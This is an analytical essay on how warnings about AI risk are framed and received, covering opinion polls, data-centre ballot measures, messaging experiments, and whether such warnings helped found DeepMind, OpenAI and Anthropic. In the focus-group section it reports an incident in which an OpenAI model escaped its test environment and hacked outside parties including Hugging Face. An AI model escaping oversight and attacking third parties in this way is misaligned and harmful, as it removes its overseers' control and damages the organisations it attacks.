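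The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was more hostile to the previous approach. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and said these standards would no longer limit innovators. The renamed centre would evaluate American and foreign models, help industry write voluntary standards and resist burdensome regulation abroad. Carvao (2025) saw the change as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition.

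Lutnick's department also told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Nobody can demonstrate what a superintelligence would do before one exists, so this focus, though a sensible use of a limited budget, tends to exclude the danger that most of the warnings are about.

### "Alignment" and "AGI"

The meaning of "alignment" has also changed. People worried about extinction adopted the word for the problem of giving a superintelligence goals that match human values. In January 2022 OpenAI used the same word for training its language models to follow users' instructions. Nobody knows yet whether that work will help with superintelligence. But a company can truthfully call its latest chatbot well aligned, and a listener may conclude that the company has solved the problem the warnings describe.

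Translation can cause similar trouble. The Chinese term usually translated as AGI, 通用人工智能, more directly means "general-purpose artificial intelligence", according to Transformer. It suggests a technology with uses in many industries, not necessarily a machine that matches the human mind. An American official who reads that China's latest five-year plan mentions "general artificial intelligence" may therefore conclude that China plans to build superintelligence first. That could be right, since the heads of several Chinese AI companies have said they are pursuing AGI, but the plan's wording is weak evidence of what the government intends.

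### Has the public turned against AI in general?

The public might turn a warning about future superintelligence into opposition to everything called AI, just as buyers of Vacherin Mont d'Or stopped distinguishing between producers. The votes on data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, look at first like evidence that this has happened. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and the overall vote against data centres was 77%, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

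None of the ballot measures asked voters what they thought of AI. They covered bans, limits on electrical capacity and the zoning of particular sites, among other questions, according to Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). An organiser in Florida told Mahoney that when he knocked on doors, people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use, local control and the economic impact of AI among voters' concerns. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 90% of public comments at local government meetings opposed new projects, with water and power among the main complaints.

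Polls give a better idea of how much opposition to data centres is about AI itself. In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear plant, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026). Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* gives the opponents' reasons. Half mentioned resources such as water and electricity, 22% the quality of life and 16% pollution. Another 14% disliked or distrusted AI, and 12% feared that it would replace workers. The last two groups, who objected to AI itself, made up at most about a quarter of opponents, and the fear of losing a job to AI is different from the fear of losing control of it.

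The timing also counts against the idea that the latest warnings caused the opposition. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that three-quarters of registered voters opposed a data centre near their home in August 2026, after a swing of 33 points in a year. Coxon did not resign from Anthropic until September. Earlier warnings could have contributed, but so could rising electricity bills.

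Mahoney traces the movement to a much older fight against environmental racism, and more recently to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from an xAI data centre. These campaigners were already fighting for their own cause, and anyone who thinks they misunderstood a warning about superintelligence overlooks that.

People don't always tell pollsters all their reasons, though, and a general unease about AI may make a higher electricity bill harder to accept. Pollsters could test this by asking some people about a data centre for AI and others about one for streaming video that uses the same amount of water and power. Existing polls offer only weak evidence. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found 65% opposed to data centres, six points fewer than Gallup found when it asked about AI data centres, but the two surveys differed in too many other ways for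 that gap to mean much.

The results do show that people will vote over the local problems AI causes, which few had done over its long-term dangers. Local bans could also slow AI development if developers run out of places to build, even though many who vote for them have never accepted any of the four premises. Advocates of caution who count those voters as supporters may lose them once a developer offers to pay for its own electricity.

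## What experiments show about the wording of AI risk messages

Advocates can choose what goes into a warning, though they cannot control how people retell it. For example, they can write about either extinction or jobs, and either quote a scientist or describe an accident. Since 2024, researchers have tested several of these choices on thousands of people.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

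Many critics share Müller and Spielkamp's view that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Britain's House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

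The objection is that public concern, newspaper space and lawmakers' time are all limited. Companies may also prefer a debate about a future superintelligence to one about a product that discriminates against people now. Someone could think the danger of extinction is real and still accept both points.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people worry less about AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with opening lines about threats to human existence, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the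 style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

People who read the extinction headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table compares their views of immediate harms with those of the control group.

| View of immediate harms | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
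|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would have a large impact | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The researchers tested many hypotheses, some of which would appear to succeed by luck, so they adjusted their results to account for that. After the adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051) and is a hint of distraction, but it did not recur in the third experiment, which was the largest. Even after reading about extinction, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

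A few extinction headlines are therefore unlikely to make people care much less about bias or lost jobs. The rest of the objection is unresolved, because participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas an editor who puts superintelligence on the front page has to leave something else off it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes individual concern from institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

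Researchers could test the claim about institutions by counting hearings, articles and grants before and after a prominent warning, but they would still have to show that the warning caused any change. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions this causal link. For example, critics say that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, but ChatGPT could have attracted the investment, and the investment could then have made people more worried about extinction. The paper accepts that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

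Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who used to make the distraction argument, has said he was wrong. He thinks campaigners against extinction risk and campaigners against present harms have often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

Messages about AI bias may also distract people from the risk of AI taking over. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises people who campaign against AI bias to define AI as a computer program that finds patterns in large amounts of data and is not conscious. In interviews and focus groups, this definition reassured people who had thought AI might one day take over, and they talked more about how humans control it. The institute ran its tests on 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024, according to FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the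 Social Implications of AI* (2026), so participants had not heard of the hacking incidents of 2026.

The definition is reassuring for a reason that has little to do with the warnings, because a system doesn't need to be conscious to pursue a goal its makers never intended, just as a chess program doesn't need to be conscious to win. FrameWorks presents its definition as a correction, but for someone worried about loss of control it works as a counter-frame.

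### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues believe that AI could cause human extinction, but in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) they advise campaigners to talk to the public about other things. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. A message scored well if people picked it as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

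Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

These scores only compare the themes with each other, so a theme could rank first with useless messages or last with persuasive ones. Every group saw messages, so nobody can tell whether any of them changed anyone's mind. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could write on a theme, and a single line about an AI therapist considerably lowered the average for mental health.

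The survey was meant to find out what would make people act, for instance by signing a petition, but it recorded what they chose on a screen. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of losing one to AI as a political issue. They often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. The theme that won the survey might therefore put little pressure on politicians.

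People who worry about jobs may press for retraining or higher unemployment benefits, neither of which would slow the development of superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday concerns will make AI matter more to voters and so create demand for measures against the larger risks as well. Their survey did not test whether making AI matter more to voters would create that demand.

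### Making a distant danger feel real

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why messages about extinction do badly. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The survey tested none of these, and a simpler possibility is that people don't believe the message. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed the reasons people gave for rejecting the one-sentence statement of May 2023. Of these people, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and many argued that other threats were more imminent. However, someone avoiding the thought of death might give the same answers.

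The third reason has some support from focus groups held in the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservatives and liberals used dials to show their reactions to a script. In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

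Before the August round, full details emerged of an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked outsiders, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the company heads in its script with this story. Most participants had not heard it, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering. The firm also rewrote other parts of the script and did not assign people to the two versions at random, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to the story.

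The 1983 television film *The Day After*, which Trippenbach and colleagues discuss, fits this explanation. It influenced opinion although nuclear war had never happened on the scale it depicted. They point out that viewers knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

Participants in the July sessions supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Advocates may not need to convince people about extinction to win support for measures like these. But none of the six would halt development, and it is hard to see why anyone would support a halt without believing the danger is very large.

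A randomised study on subjects other than AI risk suggests that making a danger feel close is only part of the task. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people use an AI system to help them write a story about how a policy problem would affect their own lives. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared these writers with people who read an expert's story on the same issue, and measured the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

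Writing the story made the problem feel closer by similar amounts in both experiments, 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. But support for action rose by only 0.16 standard deviations for science funding, compared with 0.54 for satellites. In the science funding experiment, people who already knew about the issue hardly changed their policy views. If the same is true of AI, vivid stories will change policy views less as the public becomes more familiar with the subject.

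### Beliefs change more than policy preferences

In the experiment reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a single sentence about AI's dangers had little effect on support for developing AI. After reading that AI could, among other dangers, bring about the end of humanity, 55% of people supported developing it, compared with 58% of those who read no such sentence and 59% of those who read a hopeful one. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

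Longer texts change opinions more. In May 2024 researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a short definition of AI, followed for some by a mock news article of roughly 400 words on AI's benefits or its risks. The article on risks lowered people's expectations of how AI would affect areas such as jobs, health care and education by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, but raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points.

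The same article made people less confident that science solves problems without creating new ones, by 0.22 points. That could be a problem for warnings such as the superintelligence statement of October 2025, which relies on scientists to judge when development would be safe. But the article dealt mostly with familiar risks such as medical errors and surveillance, so one about extinction could have different effects.

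Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found a similar gap between beliefs and policy in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read about the energy that AI uses, others read about how AI can save energy, and a control group read neither. On a scale from −100 to 100, the text about energy use lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points, and the text about saving energy raised it by 21. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by only 5 points after the text about energy use. Even that result is weak, because it relies on a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction. It would have just missed the usual threshold for significance on the more common two-sided test.

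Brodeur and colleagues also varied whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist, which made almost no difference. Warnings from company heads did not sway the conservatives in the Engagious sessions, but company heads have products to sell, and people may judge them differently for that reason. The negative text discussed only the environment, yet it also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by more than 10 points, so bad news about one aspect of AI apparently makes people more pessimistic about the others.

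Style seems to matter less than content. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans texts that described AI in human terms, such as "think", or versions of the same texts without such language. The two versions had much the same effect on readers' opinions. Critics who blame human-like language for exaggerated fears may be wrong about its immediate effect, though years of exposure could have a larger effect than one session.

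Another 97 of the 815 participants read articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, they thought AI was worse for society and were less confident that testing could make it safe. The results did not show clearly whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI.

The drop in confidence about testing, if real, would matter to advocates, because testing is one of the remedies they most often propose, and someone who thinks tests don't work has less reason to demand them. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which may explain some of the drop. They asked the same question about AI's effect on society both times, so the change in those answers is more convincing.

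An hour with a well-known advocate left most people's estimates of AI risk unchanged, even in a sympathetic audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys from a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the book. About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but 61% gave the same answer both times.

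Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. These groups were small, and no comparison group heard a different talk. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject and was already very worried. By comparison, the median answer AI specialists gave to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The survey therefore can't show how the talk would have affected people who would not have attended.

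### Does fear put people off?

Research on fear in general suggests that frightening messages tend to persuade people. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined results from 248 groups of participants, totalling more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations on average, and the researchers found no circumstances in which the messages reliably had the opposite effect. Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that people avoid reminders of death implies that frightening messages should often fail, but these results give that prediction little support.

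The messages worked about twice as well when they also assured people that they could do what the message recommended and that it would help. Warnings about AI cannot easily offer that assurance. A leaflet on skin cancer can tell readers to use sunscreen, but no individual can protect themselves from superintelligence. A reader can write to a politician, but that will help only if many other people do the same and several governments then act. Much of the research on fear also concerns personal health, where the frightened person is usually the one who can act, so the average effect may be smaller for a political cause.

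### What happens when opponents reply

In a public debate, people also hear replies to a message, which most of these experiments left out. Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested opposing arguments in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), using issues such as whether a city should limit its growth. An argument about preserving open space increased support for limiting growth when people saw it alone, and an argument about economic costs reduced it. When people saw both, the two largely offset each other. The strength of an argument mattered more than how often people saw it, so a campaign can't always make up for a weak message by repeating it.

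The results from Brodeur and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a reply could reduce a message's effect. The negative text raised support for regulation by 5.4 points on a 200-point scale, and the positive text lowered it by 4.2, though this decrease was not statistically significant. If the effects simply added up, reading both texts would raise support by 1.2 points. The effects may not combine this way, but an advocate whose message drew a reply would probably gain less than 5.4 points.

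Experiments also make people pay attention. The study with the mock news articles excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page. Outside an experiment, many people would never have opened the article, and those who did might have forgotten it by the time they voted. However, people may hear a warning many times from friends and newspapers, in which case a single reading would understate its effect. But in a contested debate they are likely to hear the replies many times too.

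A warning's effect also depends on how convincing the reply to it is. Engagious tested an optimistic script that promised longer lives, more food and a stronger economy, and participants did not believe many of its claims. A warning could keep much of its effect against a reply like that. Some conservative men in the sessions themselves raised an objection that is harder to answer, that China might not restrain itself if the United States did.

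Advocates sometimes fear that a warning will make sceptics more sceptical, which psychologists and political scientists call the backfire effect. It became well known after Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that some conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that Iraq had possessed them. Later researchers mostly failed to find the effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and none backfired. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock gave people evidence that contradicted their views on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage. People on both sides tended to move slightly towards the evidence or stay where they were.

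Advocates therefore have little reason to keep quiet for fear of hardening the average sceptic's views. But organised backlash can happen even if the average person's views don't change. An investor who reads a proposal to halt AI and gives $10 million to a campaign against it would barely affect the results of a survey of 2,000 people, but could easily affect an election.

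## When a warning persuades people to build the technology or invest in it

The critics in this section argue that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic exist partly because their founders and funders took warnings about superintelligence seriously. They focus on the few readers who used their money or technical skill to start AI companies, whereas survey experiments measure a warning's effect on the average reader.

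On this account, the founders reasoned, like the company heads Soares describes, that someone would build superintelligence anyway, so it had better be someone who understood the danger. That person would also have to hurry, because a careful builder who finished second might not get to decide anything.

Some documents show a founder's motive at the time, while others contain only a justification the founder gave after deciding. To show that a warning led someone to found a company, a document would have to suggest that the founder would have acted differently without the warning, and few do.

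### DeepMind and its first investors

In 2010 DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted money to build AGI, but few people were interested. *Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* investigation (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the technology investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his firm gave DeepMind its first major investment, £1.4 million. Landau-Taylor points out that Thiel also gave money to Yudkowsky's own institute.

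The introduction probably helped cause the investment, though Hassabis had been preparing to meet Thiel for a year and might have found another way to do it. It is less clear that a warning contributed. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, an essay by the philosopher Émile P. Torres, describes a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in 2001, whose stated topics included strategies to accelerate the arrival of self-improving AI. Hassabis and Legg both spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky had co-founded with Thiel and the engineer Ray Kurzweil. The conference covered the promise of AGI as well as the danger, so anyone there could have come away excited about AGI without being afraid of it.

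Thiel's motive seems to have differed from Yudkowsky's. *Book review*, a post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, reports that Thiel was comfortable investing partly because it was a contrarian bet, and stopped in late 2012 because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. According to Gizmodo, Thiel suggested in a September 2025 lecture that a modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He evidently did not end up accepting Yudkowsky's remedy, though the lecture doesn't show what he believed in 2010.

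In 2011 Legg wrote that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He had co-founded DeepMind the year before, so the remark shows that he feared the technology while he was building it, but not that fear made him start.

Critics also mention Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder whom Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced of the danger. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn replied that his fund had missed the first round and ended up with about 1% of DeepMind.

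The most direct link between a warning and an investment involves Elon Musk. Metz and colleagues describe a lunch around 2012 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, with Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind who was seeking investment. Musk said he planned to colonise Mars so that people could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed them there. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. The account relies on later interviews, but it gives a plausible motive.

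### The OpenAI emails

In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that December he and Musk founded OpenAI with several researchers.

A lawsuit between Musk and Altman later made many of their emails public. In one, dated 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American atomic bomb programme. The physicist Leo Szilárd had helped start that programme because he feared a German bomb.

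Altman sent this email privately, before the company existed, so it is good evidence of motive. But he was also pitching to Musk, a rich man whose worries about AI were well known, and had reason to choose arguments Musk would like. Bostrom had warned that nobody might be able to control a superintelligence. Altman's email does not mention extinction or loss of control, and is instead about the wrong company controlling the technology. Founding a rival company is a sensible answer to that problem but does little about the one Bostrom described.

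In June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan for a project to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". They had also been discussing a public letter calling for regulation, and Altman proposed holding it back until the project was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

Musk may have accepted Altman's plan before the quarrel with Larry Page that is often said to have led him to help found OpenAI. Metz and colleagues date the quarrel to Musk's birthday party in July 2015, a month after he accepted the plan. In their account, Page, then Google's chief executive, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Musk later called the insult "the last straw". His biographer, Walter Isaacson, dates the quarrel to 2013, in which case it could have influenced the decision.

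In August 2015 Musk hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into one careful project. According to Mallaby, quoted in *Book review*, Musk used what he heard at the meeting to double-cross Hassabis. The emails show that Musk had agreed to a rival project seven weeks before the meeting, but they don't show how he used what he heard there.

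Fear also affected how much OpenAI spent. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, asked Musk how far to raise pay offers to compete with Google and Facebook. Musk told him to do whatever it took. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This is the closest the emails come to showing that fear caused the spending, because Musk approved the spending and gave the fear as his reason in the same message. But he might have approved it anyway, since any new company needs good staff.

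A month earlier, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers had warned Musk that publishing OpenAI's work could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, answered that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything helped with recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied, "Yup", and they accepted part of the warning about openness but carried on building AI.

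By September 2017, OpenAI's founders were arguing about who would run a proposed for-profit company. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", but that the structure Musk wanted would let him become a dictator himself. They also admitted that they had not seriously considered what success would mean and had let the prospect of financial return drive their decisions, so fear was not their only motive.

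Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. That December he wrote that humanity's future was, unfortunately, "in the hands of Demis", according to Tech Emails' index of the court exhibits. The published emails are an incomplete record, because the parties to the lawsuit released messages that helped their case, as did OpenAI on its own website.

### Anthropic, xAI and Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on the language model GPT-3. According to Metz and colleagues, he thought a deal with Microsoft was making the company too commercial, and he and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman. When that failed, they left, and in 2021 a group of about 15 founded Anthropic to build AI under tighter controls. This account comes from people who spoke to reporters afterwards, so it is weaker evidence of motive than the OpenAI emails.

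Funding is a firmer link between the warnings and Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first funding round, of $124 million, and put in $25 million himself, according to Salon. So an investor persuaded by warnings helped the company start. But Amodei was already building some of the world's largest models, and he might have continued at OpenAI or found other investors. The warnings may have added a competitor without bringing anyone new into the field.

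The evidence for xAI is weaker still. Musk set it up in March 2023, the month of the pause letter, and announced it in July. In between, he said the world needed "TruthGPT", an AI that would try to understand the nature of the universe (quoted in Nielsen 2025, *ASI existential risk*). The company already existed by then, so this is a justification after the fact. Musk may have believed it beforehand, but only earlier documents could show that.

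In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces the message, and Salon also quotes it, along with Altman's joke that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

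Altman knew how OpenAI began, so his remark is some evidence of what led to its founding. But he made it almost eight years later, about Yudkowsky, who was publicly attacking his work, and Torres thinks Altman was partly teasing. Altman's emails to Musk from May and June 2015 don't mention Yudkowsky.

### The case that warnings sped up AI

Landau-Taylor says the result was predictable. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, including the then head of Yudkowsky's institute, why they expected publicity to help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. He recalls that both knew the argument, agreed that publicity could plausibly make things worse, and gave no reason to think the benefits would outweigh the harm. His account is a critic's memory of a private conversation, published 12 years later. He concedes that they were imagining a race against foreign governments, not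 competition between American companies.

Landau-Taylor also describes how the movement supplied the labs with staff. From 2015, effective altruist conferences invited the heads of AI labs to speak and recruit, and leading advocates did not publicly criticise the labs until 2022. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI and received a seat on its board. These were deliberate decisions to support a lab, so they are better evidence for the charge than a founder's memory of reading a book. But they don't show that the arguments for caution did harm, because advocates could have published the same arguments without helping the companies.

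Torres goes further and finds it plausible that there would be no race to build AGI without the people who warned about it. The essay traces many friendships, conferences and investments, but these connections alone can't show whether the race would have happened anyway.

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks worry about AI also speeds it up through practical work on alignment. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) argues that this work makes AI more useful and therefore more profitable. People often take it up because they fear superintelligence, and in doing so they help companies win customers. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was easy to provoke into saying terrible things, but researchers made ChatGPT better behaved, partly by training it on people's judgements of its answers. Nielsen thinks that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, AI would still be getting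 minor mentions deep inside the newspaper.

Nielsen believes the danger is real, which makes the problem harder. Researchers learn the most about safety by working on real systems, but that work also makes the systems more attractive to customers and investors. He calls this the "alignment dilemma" and says he is torn.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people who said AGI was imminent accepted the industry's hype and gave its companies free publicity. Some of the AI failings he lists, such as breaking the rules of chess, date from the summer of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. But his point about publicity could hold even if he is wrong about the technology, because repeating an accurate forecast can also help the companies it describes.

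### Would the money have come anyway?

Large companies were competing for AI researchers before Bostrom published his book. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto showed that a neural network could recognise everyday objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million to join. They held an auction instead, and Google, Microsoft and Baidu bid the price up to $44 million before Hinton stopped the auction and chose Google, according to Metz and colleagues. The technology's accuracy is enough to explain those bids, without any warning about AI.

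According to Fortune (2025), Altman has said that AGI as a goal was so far outside the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him about it. So there was plenty of money for image-recognition software but much less for building a machine that could think like a person. Warnings may have done more to draw researchers and money to AGI than to create the AI industry.

The table compares money from people close to the warnings with later money from large technology companies. Most of the figures come from Metz and colleagues, Torres, and Landau-Taylor.

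| Company | Early money from people close to the warnings | Later money from large technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | £1.4 million from Thiel and his firm, then a small investment from Tallinn | Google bought it for $650 million |
| OpenAI | Less than $45 million from Musk, by OpenAI's count, and $30 million from Open Philanthropy | $13 billion from Microsoft by 2024 |
| Anthropic | $25 million from Tallinn, and $500 million from FTX, whose head was a major effective altruist donor | $6 billion from Amazon and Google by 2023 |

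The later sums are much larger, which supports the reply that commercial money would have come anyway. But a company has to exist before Google can buy it, so a small early investment can have a disproportionate effect.

Warnings could also have changed the timing of AI releases. *Book review* reports that OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Until then, companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models, and Mallaby concludes that they lost their incentive to move gradually once the public took to ChatGPT. Fear of AI helped bring about both OpenAI and Anthropic, so this is probably the strongest example of warnings speeding up AI.

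Still, Google would probably have released a chatbot eventually. Its researchers had published the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and ChatGPT, in 2017. Nobody knows whether its first popular chatbot would have come one year later or five. Mallaby leans towards thinking the race was inevitable, while *Book review* disagrees and suggests that Altman and Musk set it off for their own reasons.

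### Are builders who fear the technology better?

Some builders reply that it is better for people who understand the danger to do the work. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction, because the goal was to reduce AI's harms, not to get rid of it or pause it. When DeepMind's founders sold the company, they insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered them more money than Google but refused these conditions, so they accepted Google's lower offer.

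Such conditions can weaken after a sale. In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons. The founders' fear had influenced their choice of buyer, but they had no lasting control over what Google did.

A careful company also has to reduce the risk by more than the extra competition raises it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new company raises the chance that a careful builder comes first by 20 percentage points, and that a careful builder is 10 points less likely than a careless one to cause a catastrophe. The benefit is 0.20 × 0.10, or two percentage points less risk. If the new competitor makes everyone hurry, which raises the risk by three points whoever wins, the company has raised the risk by one point overall, and founding it was the wrong decision even if the founders were all sincere.

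Founders have kept starting AI companies with much the same justification. In 2024 Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence. According to TIME, it was at least the third company whose founders thought they could build superintelligence more safely than their competitors, and the race had accelerated with each one. ChatGPT's success would have sped up the race too, so this pattern doesn't prove that the new companies caused the acceleration. But it is hard to see how a company can slow a race by joining it, unless its competitors copy its precautions or it persuades governments to restrain everyone.

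Nielsen also objects that other people will copy the ideas behind the first safe system and build less safe ones. If so, a responsible company that comes first gains only a temporary lead. It would have to use that lead to make the world better at coping with dangerous AI, which is harder than building a safe product.

### Does danger work as advertising?

A warning could also attract investors and customers who don't fear the technology at all. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, argues in *Fortune* that companies can justify the enormous cost of AI only if their product is extraordinarily powerful (*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026). He reasons that a technology that could wipe out civilisation sounds powerful enough to handle work emails. In his view, the risk can be real and the warning can still help to sell the product, whether or not anyone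 intends it. He does not claim that the people giving the warnings are lying, and his argument is separate from the accusation that companies want regulation that suits them.

Serazio notes that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the pause letter of March 2023, but the success of ChatGPT, released four months before the letter, could also explain the investment.

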